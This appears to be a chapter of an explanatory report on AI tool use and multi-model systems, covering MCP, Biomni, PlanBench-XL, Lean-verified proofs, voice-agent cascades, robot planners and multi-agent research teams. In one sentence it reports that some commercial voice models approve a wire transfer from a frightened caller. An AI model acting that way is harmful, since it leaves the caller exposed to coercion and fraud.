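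The assistant's software first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool requires. One tool here is called get_sales. Its description is "Returns yearly sales in millions of dollars", and its inputs are a company and two years. The software puts this information in the model's context window, together with the user's question.

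The model then writes the name of the tool and the inputs it wants to use. The software sends them to the server in a message like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_sales",
            "arguments": {"company": "Acme", "from": 2023, "to": 2025}}}
```

The server runs the query and returns a line of text, "2023: 40, 2024: 46, 2025: 50". The software adds this line to the context window, and the model can now answer that sales grew by 25% in two years. The model only reads and writes text and has no direct access to the database.

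In the first versions of MCP, the software opened a session with the server, and the server had to remember it. The version released in July 2026 removed sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that needs to continue work across calls can return an identifier for the model to include in its next call. The project found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. A tool can also pause to request missing information. The database company Supabase wants to use this to ask people for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

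### What the standard leaves to the model

MCP standardizes the format of messages, but the model still has to work out what a tool is for, whether the task needs it and what inputs to give it. Drexler's 2019 scheme would have selected a service by the distance between vectors. With MCP, the model selects a tool by reading descriptions, so the result depends on how well people write them. If the description of get_sales left out "in millions of dollars", the call would still work, but the model might report sales of $50 million as $50.

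According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers can also help the model by including instructions in a server that work like a user manual, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only hints, and a careless or dishonest developer can mislabel a tool.

Two other standards cover different kinds of exchange. *Agent Skills*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are written procedures. The model first reads only a skill's name and short description, then opens the full text when a task requires it. *Agent2Agent*, which Google introduced the same year, carries messages between agents that may belong to different companies. In the sales example, MCP fetches the figures, a skill could describe how the user's company prefers to calculate growth, and an Agent2Agent message could hand the whole analysis to an outside agent.

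### Adoption and governance

MCP has spread quickly. Developers build MCP software with free kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of these kits a month in July. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, writes that the company was reporting over 700 million by November, up from about 90 million a year earlier. More than 10,000 MCP connectors were available for Claude. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

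Call counts are better evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. It does not give the January count, which may have been low.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 more members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft endorsed the July release, which introduced a rule that the project must wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

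### Biomni: one model and hundreds of biomedical tools

*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a large collection of tools can add to one model. Its language model has access to 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, which it uses by writing and running programs rather than through MCP.

The researchers chose which tools to include by having a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 areas of biology and list the tasks, software and databases the papers relied on. People then removed duplicates and anything a few lines of code could do. Each remaining tool had to pass a test before joining the collection.

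When a request arrives, a separate language model first picks the resources that look relevant, so the main model doesn't have to read about all of them. The main model writes a numbered plan, then writes code for the next step and uses the result to decide how to continue.

In one task, a scientist wanted to switch off the human gene B2M with CRISPR, a method in which a short *guide RNA* leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen gene. The scientist asked Biomni how to insert the guide into a particular plasmid, a ring of DNA that can carry it into cells. Biomni used one set of tools to find the plasmid features relevant to the insertion and another to design three possible guides. It then designed short DNA strands whose ends would fit the cut plasmid in only one direction, wrote the lab instructions and simulated the finished plasmid. It also designed a primer, a piece of DNA that starts the sequencing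 used to check the result. The scientist followed the instructions exactly. Bacteria carrying the plasmid grew by the next day, and both samples the scientist sequenced matched the design perfectly.

Huang and colleagues also tested Biomni on eight kinds of research task, such as diagnosing rare diseases and finding new uses for drugs. On average, it scored 402.3% higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools, or about five times as high. An average of relative gains can be misleading, because a single task on which the model alone scores close to zero can inflate it. Biomni's lead over an agent that could call functions and run code was much smaller, at 43.0%. Most of the gain over the model alone therefore probably comes from being able to call functions and run code.

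| Test | Model alone | Coding agent | Biomni | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biological databases | – | 40.8% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| Questions about DNA and protein sequences | – | – | 81.9% | 78.8% |
| Biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 6.0% | 12.8% | 17.3% | – |

The last test had only 52 questions, so Biomni led the coding agent by about two questions. The researchers had also used a separate sample of the database and sequence questions to improve Biomni's tools.

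The systems in these comparisons did not use equal amounts of computation, since Biomni took 6 to 24 steps per task. But extra computation could not fully replace the tools, because it cannot supply a database entry that the model has never seen.

### Where tool use breaks

Tool descriptions take up space in the context window. If each is 200 tokens long, 1,665 of them take up 333,000 tokens, a third of a 1-million-token window. Irrelevant text can also mislead the model, as the surplus documents did in the experiment with written skills. The July version of MCP lets software store lists of tools and keeps them in a fixed order, which reduces repeated processing but doesn't reduce the amount of text in the context window.

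The usual solution is to let the model search for tools. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,665 simulated tools for an online shop and 327 tasks that each need at least five tool calls. The model can search by the information it has or by the information it wants. Each search returns at most 30 tools, and the model can take up to 100 turns.

| Model | Correct answers | Invalid tool calls | Searches per tool call |
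|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 21.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% | 2.0 |

Newer models may do better. If a task takes five calls in a row and one mistake ruins it, a model has to get each call right about 88% of the time to score even 51.9%.

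Gemini 3.5 Flash searched far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and took three times as many turns, but discovered fewer kinds of useful information. Models that more often searched backwards from the answer they needed did better. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved no tasks, ran almost 17 searches based on what it already had for every one based on what it needed. The phone alarm example showed the same difficulty in finding a tool that has to run first.

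Models also chose badly among the tools they had found. Liu and colleagues looked at calls in failed runs that brought the model no closer to an answer. For 78.0% of these calls, an earlier search had already returned a tool that would have helped. The models favoured tools from their latest searches, but the useful one had often come from an earlier search. In most of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, took a wrong step and never made progress again.

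The third problem is tools that fail. Liu and colleagues replaced some of the tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one working path to finish the task. Some replacements returned an error message. Others did a similar but different job, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund. A third kind returned a useless value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, without any warning. These silent failures lowered accuracy the most, because models often used the false value in later calls. When only one working path was left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to about 30%. When that path was the longest one available, it fell to 11.4%.

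PlanBench-XL gives no credit for an unfinished task. MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, gives partial credit for each correct claim in the final answer, according to *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026). Scores on the two are therefore not comparable.

### More attempts, and calling tools from code

Giving a model more chances helps only a little. When a model was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than 5 points, and all remained far below their scores with working tools. Even this gain may be hard to obtain in practice, because the software would not be able to detect that the answer was wrong. Training may also help, since Sakana's Conductor and *ToolOrchestra* both learned from results which components to call.

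Calling tools from code has a larger measured effect. Huang and colleagues compared Biomni with a version that alternated between reasoning and single actions instead of planning in code. The full version scored 20.4% higher on average across the eight research tasks.

Code helps most when a task repeats the same operation many times. One researcher gave Biomni 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from wearable sensors. If the model had opened each file with a separate call and received 2,000 tokens each time, the results would have totaled 916,000 tokens. A short program can read all the files and return only a summary.

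But a summary can also hide mistakes. Biomni concluded that body temperature rises after meals, by an average of 2.19°C and in one case by 15.56°C. A meal cannot cause a 15.56°C rise, which probably came from a faulty sensor or a change in the person's surroundings. The software reported no error because every file had loaded and every calculation had run.

A stricter interface could catch some of these problems. If the refund tool listed the values it is allowed to return, a program could reject "tuna". The program would still accept "refunded" for an order whose refund is pending, because that value is on the list even though it is false in this case.

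### Lean: an interface that checks the content

In mathematics, a program can check whether the work itself is correct. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains about 2.5 million lines of mathematics that later proofs can build on.

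On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Experts had vetted that statement in advance, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

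Nobody had to understand the argument or trust Claude to establish that it was correct. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had not released a readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians still want an explanation, which the checks don't provide.

Five days later, a group at Anthropic posted a version with only about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it proves exactly the same statements as the original and that six kernels accepted it. Any later work that relies on those statements can use either proof. The soft prompts in the earlier experiment could not be exchanged this way.

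A reliable checker can also pick out the correct answer from several. Suppose ten provers each have a 10% chance of proving a theorem, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A vote would usually miss a single correct proof, but a checker finds it every time, so the combination reaches its oracle ceiling of 65%.

Checking each piece also prevents errors from accumulating. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed a Lean proof of the theorem in September 2026, which included 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance of all being right would be less than one in a trillion. With a checker, an agent can find a faulty theorem and try again before others build on it. Dozens of agents wrote the proof together, and *Safely scaling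 multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 that later reproduced it.

The agents do not have to agree on a style or method either. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that once a statement is correct, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. In practice, a badly organised proof can be hard to repair after the surrounding code changes, and a very complicated one can use up the checker's memory.

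The checker itself can have faults. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean's developers had to investigate flaws in the kernel twice in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages.

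It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions, and considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

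## Chained models and jointly trained models in speech and robotics

A Lean proof is text, so programs can exchange it without losing anything. Speech loses its tone and timing when software transcribes it, and movement is hard to describe in words. Developers in both speech and robotics have to choose between connecting separate models through text and training one system to handle sound or movement directly.

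### The first voice mode and its replacement

ChatGPT's first voice mode, which OpenAI released in 2023, chained three models. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Engineers call this a cascade, a term also used for the separate technique of trying a cheap model before an expensive one.

The transcript leaves out much of what a listener would notice. If an assistant deletes the wrong file and the user says "great, just what I needed", the text looks the same as sincere thanks. If two people are in the room, the transcript may run their words together. If the user murmurs "mm-hmm" while the assistant is talking, the language model may treat it as a reply. Information is also lost on output, because the synthesiser has to infer from the words alone how they should sound.

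The delays add up because each model waits for the one before it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported average delays for the chain of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o replaced the chain with one network trained on text, images and audio, and responded in 0.32 seconds on average. The most common gap between speakers in human conversation is at most 0.2 seconds, according to research cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026).

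Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that voice systems built on one network still used a small separate model, the *turn detector*, to decide when the user had finished speaking. The assistant interrupted the user if the detector guessed too early and kept the user waiting if it guessed too late.

Models that take audio input do not always act on tone. Some commercial voice models approve a wire transfer that the caller authorises in a frightened voice, even though they can identify the fear when asked about it.

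### One model talks while another thinks

In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode around GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It therefore needs no turn detector. It hands questions that require web search or longer reasoning to a larger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch.

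Suppose a user asks which of two phones has the better camera. GPT-Live sends the question to GPT-5.5 and tells the user that it is checking. If the user adds that the phone also has to be small, GPT-Live can respond to that while the search continues. When GPT-5.5 returns its findings, GPT-Live works them into the conversation.

Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI keeps the two models from delaying each other. Audio has its own path, so a slow search delays only the search result. The software also starts a session with the larger model when the call begins and loads the context in advance. Other parts of ChatGPT still require separate messages, so a server divides the continuous conversation into turns and revises the latest one until it is clear who was speaking.

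GPT-Live is therefore a chain of models again, but OpenAI has divided the work differently. The first voice mode used separate models for hearing, thinking and speaking, whereas GPT-Live hears and speaks with one network and leaves only slow work to another.

The scores improved most on tasks that GPT-Live can delegate. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live scored 84.2% on GPQA, a graduate science test, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, GPT-Live scored 75.2% and the previous voice mode scored 0.7%. These gains are not all due to delegation, because the voice model changed too, but OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the voice models by themselves are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

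GPT-Live and GPT-5.5 together have not been shown to answer questions better than GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% on GPQA Diamond in Sakana's comparison, although it ran at maximum reasoning effort there. Adding GPT-Live instead makes much of that ability available in conversation.

Developers can also choose the larger model themselves. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a cheap model for booking appointments and GPT-6 Astra for difficult customer problems, and says developers can use other companies' models. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes results on τ-Voice 2.0, a test of spoken customer service with tools. GPT-Live scored 59.3% with Sol at low reasoning effort and 74.5% with Astra at medium effort, while the delay before the first sound rose only from 1.24 to 1.34 seconds.

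OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, which works without a background model, scored 45.7%. GPT-Live had some advantage in this comparison because it received extra instructions on when to delegate and spoke to a different version of the simulated caller. Several rivals have similar or higher scores, including Gemini 4 Live at 75.0% and Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, but the leaderboard does not show whether these systems also use a second model.

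GPT-Live is now the default voice in ChatGPT, where more than 150 million people a week use the voice and dictation features. An updated version reached paying users in October and developers in November, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Chains and speech models in the same tests

Many companies still build chains, because they can choose each part. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chains with three *speech-to-speech* models, which take in and produce audio directly, and two hybrids, which take in audio but use a separate synthesiser. A simulated caller made requests such as rebooking a flight. A conversation passed on accuracy if the agent completed the task, followed the rules and pronounced details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passed on experience if the agent spoke at the right times,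 kept its answers short and made progress.

| System | Type | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | Chain | 50% | 1% |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, Conversational v3 | Chain | 49% | 2% |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | Chain | 21% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Hybrid | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 47% | 57% |

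The most accurate chains were slow, taking more than 5 seconds on average when they used a tool. Chains with faster language models were less accurate. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was nearly as accurate as the best chains and scored far higher on experience.

The chain with GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 out of 1 for keeping to its instructions and the facts it had received, compared with 0.36 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. So the chain's stronger language model gave it an advantage, even though the overall accuracy scores were close.

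Transcription was a weak point for the chains. When the caller had a French accent, their task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, while none of the speech-to-speech models lost significant accuracy. With café noise, the chains lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models at most 5 on average. A language model that receives the wrong confirmation code will look up the wrong booking, however well it reasons. Across the seven chains, the accuracy of transcribed names and codes correlated strongly with task completion (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

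Popoca Moran and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, though with only one human voice. They recorded 47 lines in Spanish for a truck company negotiating a freight price, and played them to GPT-Live and two chains. The chains used the same recogniser, language model and synthesiser but connected them with different software, Pipecat and LiveKit.

| | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
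|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait, all responses | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Median wait without a tool | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| Median wait with a tool | 2.81 s | 3.23 s | 3.07 s |
| Responses that used a tool | 65% | 65% | 33% |
| Errors in transcribed words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Errors in transcribed amounts | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-Live had the shortest overall wait, apparently because it used tools half as often as the Pipecat chain. Pipecat was faster both in responses that used tools and in those that didn't, but the test setup favoured it. Pipecat ran on the same computer as the recordings, while about 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's wait was the audio's trip through OpenAI's service and back.

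A chain's total delay can be shorter than the sum of its stages' delays, because stages can overlap. The recogniser took about 0.23 seconds to finish its transcript, but it worked while the turn detector was still checking whether the speaker had stopped, so it added almost nothing to the wait. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) extends this overlap to tool calls, starting one before the user has finished speaking if the partial transcript makes the request predictable. This cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

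The chains did worse at handling amounts and interruptions. In a separate test of 15 calls per system, the truck company sometimes said "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking. Both chains usually stopped speaking and often treated the sound as an answer. An "ok" led to a recorded agreement in three calls with the Pipecat chain, two with the LiveKit chain and none with GPT-Live. Both chains used their default settings. A rule that ignores very short interruptions might prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also make the agent ignore a caller who says "no".

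Chains can still do well with human callers. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants spoke to two unnamed systems and chose the one they preferred. A standard chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of the tasks that required tools, the third-best result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model participants liked most, completed 74.6%. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed. Other chains did much worse. Its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists Deepgram's at 73.7% and Inworld's at 69.9%, so the choice of parts matters as much as the choice to use a chain.

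### A planner and a movement model

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot's joints. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced one called Gemini Robotics 1.5, together with a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The planning model can call tools such as web search and writes instructions for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in ordinary language.

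In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a user asks a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish according to local rules. The planner searches the web for the rules and uses camera images to assign each object to a category. It then gives the movement model a written instruction for one step, such as putting a can into the recycling bin. The movement model combines this instruction with its view of the table and moves the arm. The planner checks new images to see whether the step worked, then moves on or tries again.

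The instruction does not specify where to grip the can or how to avoid the cup next to it, but the movement model can work out these details from the camera images it also receives. The language model in a voice chain receives only the transcript. Passing text between components therefore loses less information when the next component also receives the original input.

In its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* report (2025), Google DeepMind compared the pair with two alternatives on multi-step tasks. The pair made more progress than the movement model alone, and more than the movement model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, as its planner. Because the second comparison changes only the planner, it indicates that a robot planner benefits from training on physical scenes, as Sakana's small orchestrator benefited from training for its role.

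### Passing a vector at two speeds

A planner can spend several seconds on a web search while the arm stays still, but a hand closing on a glass needs corrections many times a second. Written instructions would be too slow and too vague for that. In Helix, which the robot company Figure introduced in February 2025, a slow part sends a fast part a vector instead of text.

The slow part is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It interprets the images and the instruction 7 to 9 times per second and summarises them in a vector. The fast part has 80 million parameters. It uses the latest vector, its own camera images and readings from the robot's joints to produce 200 commands per second for the upper body.

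The fast part therefore sends a command every 5 milliseconds but gets a new vector only every 110 to 140 milliseconds, so it uses each vector for about 22 to 29 commands. If the glass slips before a new vector arrives, the current one still represents the earlier scene, so the fast part must be able to react from its own images.

During training, Figure gave the slow part of Helix slightly older inputs than the fast part, to match the delay in the working robot. It also trained both parts together on about 500 hours of demonstrations, so errors in the movements changed the weights of both. The vector could then come to represent whatever the fast part needed, even if nobody could put it into words.

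This makes the slow part harder to replace. A new vision-language model would produce vectors that the fast part had not been trained to use, a problem similar to that of the replacement soft prompts, which failed when paired with a component they had not been trained with. By contrast, Google DeepMind's test with a different planner needed only a model that could write instructions.

### When to chain and when to train together

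Different speeds are a reason to use separate parts, provided that the fast part can continue while the slow one works. In ChatGPT's first voice mode, the synthesiser could not start speaking until the language model had written some text, so its speed was of little use. By contrast, GPT-Live can keep talking, and the fast part of Helix can keep adjusting the robot's grip. Parts that run at different speeds can still be trained together, as Helix's were.

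Scarce joint data is a strong reason to use a chain in robotics. To teach a movement model local recycling rules through demonstrations alone, a company would have to record robots sorting waste in many towns, whereas a planner can read the rules. The evidence that joint data is scarce is weaker in speech, because a single speech model can learn to reason well. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 96.6% on the leaderboard's spoken reasoning questions at high effort and 71.8% at minimal effort. At launch, the higher setting also raised the delay from 1.12 seconds to 2.33, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Delegation in speech therefore seems to have more to do with delay than with scarce data.

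In both fields, a chain has an advantage when parts need to be replaced separately. OpenAI can give GPT-Live a newer reasoning model, and a robot company can change its planner, without retraining the part that speaks or moves. This advantage matters most where one component improves much faster than the others, as language models have.

Chained models can lose information when one component passes text to the next. This is a reason to train speech models jointly, since accents and amounts caused many of the chained models' errors. The argument is weaker in robotics if the movement model has its own cameras. Giving a later component the original input can sometimes recover what the text leaves out, without training the whole system together.

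Direct audio input does not fix timing, though. The hybrids in *EVA-Bench* received the caller's audio directly, yet almost none of their conversations passed the benchmark's test of user experience. Tight timing requires a component that can perceive and act without waiting for the rest of the system, such as GPT-Live's voice model or the fast part of Helix. Developers have the most reason to train hearing with speaking, or seeing with moving, and the least reason to build web search into the same network.

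## Teams of agents built from one model: Anthropic's research system

In Anthropic's research feature for Claude, a lead agent splits a question among several workers, which search the web at the same time. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes a version in which the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the workers were copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, so all the workers had the same weights.

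### One question, step by step

In one test, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team of agents found the answer, but a single agent searching for one thing at a time did not.

The lead agent first writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Suppose the task is to list the board members of 70 companies, and finding each board means reading 10,000 tokens of web pages. A single agent would have to read 700,000 tokens, three and a half times what fits. The lead agent could give ten workers seven companies each. Each worker would read 70,000 tokens in its own context window and return a list of names. If each list is 1,000 tokens long, the lead agent reads only 10,000 tokens of results.

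Each worker needs a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Here the instruction might be to find the current directors of seven named companies in their latest filings and return a table. Early versions of Anthropic's system gave vaguer instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

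Each worker searches, evaluates the results and refines its next search. When all the workers have reported, the lead agent looks for gaps and can send out more workers. A separate citation agent then matches the statements in the report to their sources. The lead agent cannot redirect workers while they search, and one slow worker can delay the whole team.

The lead agent usually starts three to five workers at once, and each worker runs several tools in parallel. Anthropic found that working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question, so the lead agent now has instructions on how much effort to spend. It uses one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and can use more than ten workers for complex research.

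### How much the extra tokens explain

On Anthropic's internal research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so it would raise a score of 40% to 76%, for example.

The team also used far more computation than a single agent. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* puts the team's use at 3.75 times a single agent's. If that ratio held on the internal test, the team's score per token was about half the single agent's.

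Anthropic writes that such teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and model choice raised this to 95%. These figures describe how scores varied on a different test, so they do not mean that tokens caused 80% of the 90.2% gain. Measuring how much of the gain came from tokens would require comparing a team with a single agent that uses the same amount of compute.

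Epoch AI argues, though, that a single agent might not have been able to use that many tokens, because fitting them into one context would have required long-context abilities that language models lacked at the time. Claude Fable 5.2's window of 1 million tokens would now hold all 700,000 tokens in the example. But Epoch AI expects separate contexts to stay useful even when everything fits, because models can confuse similar passages in a long text.

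### From written instructions to trained swarms

Anthropic's engineers improved the lead agent mostly by rewriting its instructions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide when and how to split a task. The resulting feature, Agent Swarm, appeared in January 2026 and has no predefined roles. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* reports that the feature could run up to 100 workers, make more than 1,500 tool calls and finish 4.5 times as fast as an agent working in sequence.

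In April, Kimi K2.6 raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 tool calls, and Kimi K3 now runs the swarm, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. The coordinating agent can also reassign work when a worker fails or stalls, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*.

The reported speed-up was still 4.5 times with a limit of 300 workers. One possible reason is that some work cannot happen in parallel. Suppose planning and combining the results take a fifth of the time a single agent would need, and the rest divides perfectly. A hundred workers would then finish 4.8 times as fast as one agent and 300 workers 4.9 times as fast, and adding more workers could never bring the speed-up to 5 times. Measuring speed also doesn't show whether the swarm can solve problems that one copy of Kimi cannot.

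Coding products also use teams of agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each worker can have its own context window, instructions and tool permissions. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AOrchestra* that developers usually have to design these workers in advance.

In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding less suitable for teams of agents than research, because agents can work on fewer parts of it independently. Some programming can now be divided very well. For example, dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean could check each intermediate theorem separately, which is rarely possible for a part of an ordinary program.

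### What differs when the weights are the same

Ruan and colleagues describe an agent as a combination of an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. Agents that share a model can still differ in the other three. In AOrchestra, the system Ruan and colleagues present, an orchestrator chooses all four each time it creates a worker agent.

Adding copies of one model adds little new competence. Suppose a model lacks the knowledge to answer 20% of questions and answers the rest correctly 90% of the time, and each copy's errors on those are independent of the others'. One copy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A majority vote among three copies scores about 78%, and adding more copies can't raise the score above 80%. Scoring higher requires a tool that supplies the missing knowledge or a model that already has it. This fits what happened with Sakana's Conductor, which lost most of its lead over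 GPT-5 when all its workers were GPT-5.

Agents can divide work even when they all have the same abilities. Ten copies of one model, for example, can each look up a different set of companies at the same time.

A fresh context can also make a copy more accurate. A worker looking up seven companies doesn't have pages about the other 63 in its context, where they could cause errors, and a mistake in one worker's search doesn't affect the other searches. Workers can also try different approaches instead of all following the first one that looks promising.

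Independent checking can also help, because a second copy of the model that has not seen the original reasoning may catch a mistake the first copy missed. But both copies have the same gaps in knowledge, so the checker may accept the same wrong answer. It is more useful if it can run the code or open the original source.

AOrchestra's results suggest that these benefits can be large even with one model. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 82.0% of software repair tasks, compared with 64.0% for a simple single agent. The single agent also reached 82.0% when it got three attempts and any success counted, so extra attempts could explain that gain. They could not fully explain the gains on the other two tests. AOrchestra scored 80.0% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 52.9% on command-line tasks, while the single agent reached 66.1% and 47.1% with three attempts. However, the systems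 had unequal budgets, and the software around the model differed in other ways.

### When teams helped and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison, giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and team design.

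The researchers compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and software joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator, which assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

The table shows each single agent's average score and how much three of the team designs changed it. The changes are relative, so a 70% fall from 56.8% gives a score of 17.0%.

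| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The hybrid team had the smallest fall in planning performance, at 39%. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams lowered performance by 0.3%, but this average hides how widely the results varied.

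The financial tasks were easy to divide. For a question about a merger, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do the research in sequence and covered less.

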